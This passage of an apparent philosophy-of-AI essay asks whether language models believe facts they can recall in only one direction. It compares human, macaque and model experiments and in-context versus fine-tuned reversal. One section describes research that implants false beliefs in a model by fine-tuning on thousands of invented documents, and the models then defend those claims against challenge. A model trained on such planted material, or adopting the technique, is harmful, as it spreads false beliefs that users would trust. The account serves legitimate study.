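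For unrelated pairs, accuracy improved on every test. For related pairs, it improved only between tests in the same direction. In the second experiment, with 30 people and many kinds of relation, accuracy on unrelated pairs rose by 24 percentage points from the first test to the second. On related pairs it rose by 3 points, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy on related pairs then rose by 9 points on the third test, which returned to the original direction, so there had still been room to improve.

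Popov and colleagues conclude that people store unrelated pairs as one link and related pairs as two. They suggest that people may treat a related pair as a single compound whose meaning depends on word order, as a "forest hunter" differs from a "hunter forest". Or people may store the relation itself, with "works in" stored separately from its converse, "is a workplace for".

The staircase is better evidence for separate links than a low correlation would be, because lapses of attention during a test would not produce a staircase. But the experiments had no group tested in only one direction, and every series began with the first word of each pair as the cue. People also already knew that teachers work in classrooms, so they may have handled the related pairs in some other way, for instance by repeating a familiar phrase.

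The invented celebrities fall between the two kinds of pair. Directing a film is a meaningful relation, but nobody associates Daphne Barrington's name with *A Journey Through Time* before reading about her. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a person who learned about her would form one link or two.

If people do store some pairs as two links, we still say they know that teachers work in classrooms, so separate storage is no reason to deny that a model has a belief. People may then resemble the models that appear to store two entries for each fact. But people did about equally well on the first two tests of related pairs, before practice could have helped them with the second direction, so they had formed both links from studying each pair in one order. Models store a second entry only when their training makes them predict the item that came first.

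### People and models on the same task

These experiments differ from the reversal experiments in many ways, so their results are hard to compare. Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, gave people and models the same material. They invented a ranking of five famous Americans (Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy) by chess ability, so neither people nor models would know it in advance.

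The learners saw statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein", and judged whether they were true or false. Each pair of names always appeared in the same order, with both "better" and "worse". The learners went through the resulting eight statements twenty times, with feedback after each answer. The test covered every pair of names in both orders, without feedback. It included reversed statements, such as "Einstein is worse than Lincoln", and comparisons between people who were further apart in the ranking.

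Han and McClelland recruited 72 people and analysed the results of the 54 who had learned the original statements to at least 80% accuracy. In one condition Einstein ranked above Presley, as most people would expect, and in the other Presley ranked above Einstein. Mean test accuracy was 0.90 in the first condition and 0.86 in the second, and people did well on every kind of statement, including the reversed ones.

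The models were DeepSeek 67B Chat and two versions of Llama with 70 billion weights. After fine-tuning, they correctly judged every original statement as true or false, but their accuracy on reversed statements fell to chance (50%).

Because the models judged complete sentences, this test can expose contradictions that the open-ended reverse questions cannot. A model contradicts itself if it accepts that Lincoln is better than Einstein but denies that Einstein is worse than Lincoln. Accuracy was at chance, so this happened with about half of the reversed statements. Herrmann and Levinstein's second condition forbids this kind of incoherence. It also violates the norm that Hofweber and colleagues would apply to a chat model if its states count as beliefs, though neither group discusses this experiment.

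The result also helps answer whether association is enough to pass a recognition test. An association between "Lincoln" and "Einstein" can't show which of them is the better player, and the models failed here even though the question included both names.

#### How people reversed the statements

After the test, Han and McClelland asked participants whether they had kept an explicit ranking in mind during it. Thirty-seven had, while 17 had relied on a ranking less or not at all. The 37 were about 10 percentage points more accurate on average, mainly because they did better on comparisons between people who weren't neighbours in the ranking. They also took roughly the same time over every kind of statement.

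People without a ranking took longer over reversed statements than over the ones they had learned. This suggests that they remembered the original statement and worked out the reversed one from it, rather than having both stored. Their belief in the reversed statement looks tacit. The evidence is indirect, since it depends on people's accounts of their own thinking and on response times from a small group.

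The people with a ranking had combined separate statements, without being told to, into a single order that they could read in either direction. Someone who knows that the order runs Lincoln, Einstein, Kennedy can tell both that Lincoln is better than Einstein and that Einstein is worse than Lincoln. Han and McClelland think people succeed because they actively reorganise what they learn, not because they have better memories than the models, which remembered the original statements perfectly.

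#### Why the comparison is not exact

The true-or-false format makes this a weak test of backward recall. A person who reads "Einstein is worse than Lincoln" sees both names, so they can use "Lincoln" to recall the statement they studied. Because nobody had to supply a missing name, the human results show that people can reverse a remembered statement, but not that they could have named Lincoln when asked about Einstein.

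People also had more opportunity to think. They could take as long as they wanted over each answer, and could rehearse reversed statements in their heads while learning. If they did, they effectively trained on both orders, although the screen showed only one. Han and McClelland let some models reason in writing before answering, but only when the statements were in the prompt, not when the models had been fine-tuned on them. The fine-tuned models might have done better if they had first written down what they had learned.

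The 80% rule excluded a quarter of the people but none of the models. Testing reversal makes sense only for people who have learned the original statements, but those who remained may also have been better at reasoning with what they remembered.

Han and McClelland trained the models by adding a small set of trainable weights and leaving the original weights fixed. They tried eight combinations of settings. Training repeated the same few sentences 75 times in identical wording, which might teach a model little more than which sentence to call true. Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed after much more varied training from scratch, so the training method is unlikely to explain the whole difference between people and models. It might still explain why Han and McClelland's models did so badly when they were given both names.

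### Humans and macaques

Macaques seem to learn pairs in one direction only, according to van Kerkoerle, Pape and colleagues in *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*. They tested 55 people and four macaques, pairing pictures with made-up spoken words in one experiment and with abstract shapes in another. Every pair had a fixed order during training, but the researchers then scanned the brains of people and macaques while presenting correct and incorrect pairs in both orders. A stronger response to an incorrect pair would suggest surprise, and so show that the person or animal had learned the correct one.

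People's brains responded more strongly to incorrect pairs in both orders, with no detectable difference between the orders. The macaques' brains did so only in the order they had learned. In the second experiment, people also rated how often they had seen each pair. They rated reversed correct pairs almost as familiar as pairs in the original order, and far more familiar than incorrect pairs that had appeared equally often.

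The study avoids a common problem with animal experiments because the macaques did not have to perform a task, which they might have failed for some unrelated reason. But the study used few macaques, so it is risky to generalise. They also needed far more training than people in the experiment with spoken words, about 960 further presentations of each pair. A reviewer for eLife, which published the study, objected that the researchers had continued training the macaques until they showed an effect in the learned direction. The reviewer also pointed out that the human participants had years of schooling, which makes it hard to attribute the difference to biology. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues reply that even infants of four to five months appear to reverse such pairs.

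People's surprise at incorrect reversed pairs does not prove that they formed a backward link. Suppose someone has learned that a picture of a toy comes before a certain shape. When the shape appears first and a different toy follows, they could notice the mismatch by recalling which shape follows that toy. The same doubt applies to models that choose Barrington's name from a list.

Baboons that learn a pair in one order may keep a trace of it that they can't use in reverse. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers in which 20 baboons learned pairs of shapes to above 80% accuracy, then scored 54% when the order was reversed (chance was 50%). The baboons then learned reversed pairs slightly faster when they matched the original pairs than when they didn't. This is close to the relearning test one would use to look for a trace of the reversed fact in a language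 model.

The macaques' and baboons' failures are closer in degree to the model's than anything in the human experiments with pairs, but they don't have the same bearing on belief. If a macaque believes anything about a pair, it may be that the shape follows the toy, which does not imply that the toy follows the shape. As van Kerkoerle and colleagues observe, it is a fallacy to conclude that A is likely to be present when B appears just because A has always come before B. People may reverse such pairs more readily than logic allows. The reversed statement about Barrington does follow from the original, so a model that believed the original would be missing a real consequence of it.

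### Whether models deserve the same treatment as people

According to the parity argument, people who can recall a fact in only one direction still believe it, so models that recall it in only one direction must believe it too. These experimenters weren't arguing about belief, but their results are relevant to each step of the argument.

The alphabet is the best case for the argument that failing to recall something backwards, even almost completely, does not by itself show that someone lacks the belief. Someone asked which letter comes before R may have to start from an earlier letter and recite until they reach R. Their immediate recall may be almost entirely one-way, and they may never have rehearsed the letters backwards, but we would still say they believe that Q comes before R.

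That shows we can't infer from the reversal curse alone that a model has no belief, but it doesn't show that the model has one. We credit people with beliefs about the alphabet partly because they nearly always find the answer when they search for it. Chaudhry and colleagues' model searches in a similar way, but only after extra training, and it often fails.

The example of the student who forgets Vientiane is weaker than it first seems, because one-way recall in people usually has a cause other than the direction of learning, such as a word that is hard to produce or a cue with too many associations. These causes don't explain the model's failure, which persisted even when Chaudhry and colleagues gave their model practice in producing the names. When training puts the description before the name, the model instead fails to recall the description from the name. The student probably has a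 link from Laos to Vientiane that she can't use at the moment, but the model shows no sign of having a link in the direction it fails.

The gap between the two directions is also much larger in GPT-3 than in people. GPT-3 answered nearly all the forward questions about the description-first celebrities and almost none of the reverse ones. People in Murdock's experiments did nearly equally well in both directions. Even Popov and colleagues' related pairs, which give the best evidence that people store two links, produced no comparable gap. A person with two separate links resembles a model trained on a fact in both orders, so independent associations in people give no reason to treat a model trained in only one order like that person.

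Treating people and models alike can also count against the model. We excuse the student's failure partly because she would recognise the right answer. The people in Han and McClelland's experiment passed a similar test, and the models did not. Anyone who argues that people and models should be judged alike should accept this result as evidence too, though models that had learned only eight sentences about chess may not be typical. The models in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* did better when they were shown the right name, at least for facts with the name first.

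A person who recalls a fact in only one direction can still believe it if they can reach it by another route, recognise it or use it. Whether the same is true of a fine-tuned model depends on whether it has those other abilities, and the evidence on that is mixed.

A fairer comparison would teach people about the invented celebrities with the name always first, then ask them for the names, and would vary how much time they have to think about each sentence. An experiment from 1970 that Kahana describes gives some evidence that this time would matter. People saw one word pair per second and had to read the words aloud, so they had little chance to rehearse them silently. Partway through learning, people tested forwards recalled more words than people tested backwards. If people with no time to rehearse also struggled to name Daphne Barrington from her film, much of the difference between people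 and models would come from what people do with a sentence after reading it.

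## What a model can reverse in its prompt and not from its weights

A language model that fails on reverse questions about facts in its weights can usually answer them when the facts are in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues tested this with four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion weights. Each prompt contained three worked examples, then one statement from Experiment 1, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", and a question that reversed it. The smallest model reversed 29 of the 30 statements that gave the description before the name (96.67%), and every other score was 100%.

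This test is easy because a model could pass by copying the name from the sentence just before the question. Lampinen and colleagues made it harder by putting the entire training set in the prompt, so the model had to find the right person among many. Gemini 1.5 Flash still reversed the name-first facts almost perfectly, whereas fine-tuning the same model on the same documents left its accuracy near zero.

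The model also did better with made-up words when the facts were in its prompt than after fine-tuning, but the difference was smaller than with the celebrities. The researchers wrote 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". In-context accuracy in the celebrity test also fell when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense words.

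If the model were applying a general rule for reversing statements, the choice of names shouldn't matter. But Lampinen and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar words make a long prompt harder to use. If so, the model may be able to reverse the right sentence but have trouble finding it. Giving the model one nonsense sentence at a time would help separate these explanations.

### The inference and its premise

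The model can easily work out who directed *A Journey Through Time* when the prompt says that Daphne Barrington is the director. When the prompt contains only the question, the model has the film's title but not the premise it needs to infer the answer.

The in-context results rule out the explanation that the model can't make the inference. They don't show whether the premise is missing from the weights or is stored there but the model doesn't retrieve it when asked the question.

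Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, set out the contrast using the fact that Plato taught Aristotle:

| Question | The fact is in the prompt | The fact is only in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | The model answers | The model answers |
| Who taught Aristotle? | The model answers | The model fails |

Small models trained from scratch on 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations with their converses showed the same pattern. The models learned nearly all the facts in both directions, but learned 200 facts in only one. They could recall those 200 facts in the forward direction and reverse facts in the prompt, but they almost never answered the reverse questions from their weights.

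The paper takes its title from experiments on rats in the 1920s and later. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but went straight to what they needed when they later became hungry or thirsty. They had learned where the food and water were before this was useful to them. The paper argues that language models rarely learn this way, because training teaches them what helps with the current prediction and little else.

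Another of their experiments suggests that word order isn't the only cause of the problem. They invented 4,096 codes, each with a label and a list of which symbol stands for which. Some training documents gave a code's list, and others used the code to encode a message. For some codes, certain symbols appeared in the list but never in a message. Given the label, the model could recite the list, and it could encode those symbols when the list was in the prompt. But when the prompt contained only the label and a message made of those symbols, it almost always failed to encode the message.

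Here the question contained the cue that lets the model recite what it needs. So a model that can recall a premise from a cue may not be able to use it without writing it down first. A model that wrote out the list first should succeed, since it can do both steps separately.

Similarly, a model that can describe Barrington perfectly might fail to combine that description with a new fact about the film's director if it has to answer immediately. But these were small models trained on artificial codes, and a large pretrained model may do better.

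### Making the inference during training

A person reading that Daphne Barrington directed a film might think, "so the director of that film is Daphne Barrington", and remember both versions, but ordinary training has no step in which the model restates a fact in reverse.

Lampinen and colleagues asked a language model to write down what follows from each training sentence, giving it examples such as inferring "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax". They also put the whole training set in the prompt and asked what follows from one document when combined with the others. They then fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on both the original documents and the inferences.

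On the celebrities, this raised reverse accuracy almost to the in-context level. It also improved the results on the nonsense comparisons, and on the invented hierarchy of animals and objects it often worked better than putting the documents in the prompt. The inferences only stated what already followed from the training data. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to the way people can learn something just by thinking.

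The comparison with a thoughtful reader is imperfect, because the researchers decided that the model should draw these inferences and showed it how to reverse a sentence. Chaudhry and colleagues also found that adding inferences about one invented hierarchy to the training data didn't help the model with a second hierarchy that lacked them. A person in the habit of reversing sentences would presumably do so with the next thing they read.

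### Putting the premise back in the prompt

A model can also infer the reverse when it is asked the question, if the original fact is in its prompt. *Latent learning* tested this with an "oracle", a procedure that always places at least one relevant training document in the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones. The small models then answered most of the reverse questions they had failed before. Irrelevant documents alone made little difference, so the models needed the fact itself and not just a longer prompt.

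Models had to learn how to use a relevant document even when it was in the prompt. In the main experiment, one training sequence in eight contained both a fact and its reversal. When the researchers removed these sequences, the models correctly answered only about 12% of the reverse questions, although the oracle had supplied relevant documents throughout training and testing. The ability to reverse a statement in the prompt therefore seems to come from training on texts that state facts in both directions. The web contains many such texts, which may be why pretrained models do it so well.

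As the researchers acknowledge, the oracle leaves out the hardest part because it always finds the right document. A real system would have to search for it. That should be easy in Barrington's case, because stored text has no preferred direction and her sentence contains the film's title. An ordinary text search for the title would find the sentence as readily as a search for her name. The search would be harder if the question described the film without naming it, or if thousands of documents mentioned the film.

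### Guessing a name and checking it

Without a document to consult, a model has to produce the premise itself. Reasoning in writing can help, because what the model writes becomes part of its prompt. But it can write "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" only if something first leads it to her name. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* makes the more general point that step-by-step reasoning helps a model work with information already available to it, but doesn't guarantee that a reverse question will retrieve what it learned in the forward direction.

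Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented categories modelled on real ones, then taught it to reason about them. If the model had learned that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, it could work out that dogs are warm-blooded about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. Each step supplies the cue for the next, since "dogs" leads to "mammals" and "mammals" leads to "warm-blooded". The model could also do this for a second set of categories on which it had never practised reasoning. But when a question could be answered only by reversing a single fact, it did much worse than with the documents in its prompt.

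The invented celebrities are a case of this kind, so the model had to guess names and check them. The researchers rewarded it for correct answers about 30 of the celebrities and tested it on 30 others. In the published example about the free-diver, the question did little to narrow the search. The model considered a choreographer, an astronaut and a journalist, and twice went back to people it had already ruled out.

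A simple calculation shows why such a search often fails. Suppose a model goes through n names in random order, without repeating any. It accepts the right name with probability r when it reaches it, and wrongly accepts each other name with probability e. It succeeds only if it accepts none of the wrong names before reaching the right one, so

P(success) = r · (1 − (1 − e)ⁿ) / (n · e)

With 120 names, r = 0.9 and e = 0.02, the model succeeds about 34% of the time, even though it judges each wrong name correctly 98% of the time. With 1,000 names, it succeeds less than 5% of the time. These error rates are invented for illustration; only the number of names matches the experiment. This method could not find one person among everyone in a large model's training data unless the question narrowed the candidates.

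Questions about the real world usually narrow the possible answers. According to Gekhman and colleagues, reasoning helps partly through factual priming, in which writing down related facts leads the model to the answer. For instance, a model that can't answer which band first played at the Boardwalk club might write that the club was in Manchester, then list bands from Manchester, and so reach Oasis. They also found that the extra text helps independently of its meaning, apparently because it gives the model more computation before it answers. The extra computation could help a model find a weak link from B to A, but it can't create a link where none exists.

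Other recent tests suggest that reasoning often helps models recall facts. Calderon and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact only if it could answer both forward and reverse questions in different wordings. Among the facts that models had stored but didn't know by this standard, reasoning recovered 40% to 65%. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, by default, four reasoning models didn't reason about stored facts as well as they could, and that further training with rewards improved this reasoning. These models had learned to reason mainly about subjects such as mathematics and programming, where the problem contains most of the information they need.

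Of these studies, only the one by Chaudhry and colleagues controlled the order in which the model had learned each fact. None shows that reasoning lets a model recall A directly from B.

### How firmly models hold facts from training

The reversal experiments, which make trained-in facts look shallow, usually teach each fact through paraphrases of a single sentence. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models much more thoroughly and tested how far the resulting states behave like beliefs. They checked whether a model uses a fact in related tasks, whether it maintains the fact when challenged, and whether its internal representation of the fact resembles those of things it already took to be true.

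Researchers compared three ways of introducing each of 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B: a persuasive prompt, a direct edit to the weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true. The claims ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

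The edited models seldom used a claim unless asked about it directly. Models with the claim in their prompt and models trained on documents both used it in many other tasks. For example, they would use the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and the claim could affect their estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance costs.

The researchers challenged the claims by telling the models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and by having another model argue against the claims over four turns. Models that had a claim only in their prompt often abandoned it. Most of the trained models kept theirs, except for some of the least plausible claims, and sometimes tried to convince the other model. In a separate test on a reasoning model, up to about 1,200 tokens of critical reflection made almost no difference.

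The internal evidence was less clear. Probes usually classified the false claims as true, whether they came from the prompt or from training. A more demanding probe, designed to find any simple difference between the false claims and genuine knowledge, could pick out most of the claims learned in training but not the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues note that such a difference might come from the style of the invented documents, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the claim.

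Dispositionalists and interpretationists have good reason to say that these models believe that cakes bake at 450°F. The claim also spreads to other tasks, which is the kind of evidence representationalists want. So information in the weights is not always too inflexible to be belief.

These results don't show that thorough training removes the reversal curse. The main tests didn't include reverse questions, and 40,000 varied documents would probably state a claim in many orders. But the researchers found that the variety of the documents was a major reason the claims spread to other tasks, and that training on paraphrases worked less well. The model's grasp of Barrington may be shallow partly because it read so little about her.

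Some of the trained models were also inconsistent. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street were inconsistent in a similar way, but he corrected them once he noticed the conflict.

### Which system has the belief

"The model" can refer to the weights alone, to the weights processing a particular prompt, or to a larger system that also reasons in writing and looks things up. These three may differ in what they believe about Barrington.

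The weights are the natural candidate for lasting beliefs because they stay the same between conversations. The fact that they do nothing by themselves doesn't rule this out, since people keep their beliefs in dreamless sleep. A dispositionalist can describe what the weights would produce if run on various prompts.

If the prompt contains the fact, a model can use its weights and the prompt together to answer in both directions and to reason further from the fact. Beliefs can be brief, so the model may believe the fact even if this ability lasts only as long as the conversation. Someone who glances at a clock believes that it is ten past three, and may forget it a minute later.

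A better objection is that a model can reason from a statement in its prompt without believing it, as it does when the user asks it to suppose that the statement is true or to play a character who thinks so. The tests by Slocum and colleagues support this objection, because the models often gave up the prompted claims when challenged. But those claims were false and usually conflicted with what the weights already contained, so the models could return to that earlier information. A model has no conflicting information about who directed *A Journey Through Time*. It might keep to the statement in its prompt when challenged in the same way, and then the test would give no evidence that it had only been supposing the statement was true.

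If a prompted fact is a belief, it belongs to the conversation and not to the weights. The same weights can run in thousands of conversations at once, and one prompt might describe Barrington as a director while another describes Barrington as a dentist. It would be strange to call this a contradiction in the weights.

Philosophers have debated whether a person can believe something that is stored outside their head. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. They argued that he believes what is in the notebook even before he looks it up, because he relies on it as other people rely on memory. A model that reliably searched its own collection of documents would be in a similar position. It could believe that the director of the film is Daphne Barrington before anyone asked, even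 if it could not recall her name from its weights alone.

Neither of the experimental systems quite fits this description. With the oracle, the researchers put the relevant document in the prompt, as if a friend always opened Otto's notebook at the right page. Chaudhry and colleagues' model searched for itself, but not reliably enough for anyone to depend on it as Otto depends on his notebook. When its search succeeds, the answer stays in its prompt for the rest of the conversation, but it is more natural to say that the model has worked out who the person is than that it believed this all along.

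In the reversal curse, inflexibility is a more serious objection to saying that a model believes a fact than impermanence is. A fact in the prompt may disappear within minutes, but until then the model can use it whichever half the question mentions. The fact about Barrington stays in the weights indefinitely, but a question about her film will not bring it up. The objection applies only to facts learned this narrowly, since the false claim about cakes was also in the weights and affected answers to questions that never mentioned it.
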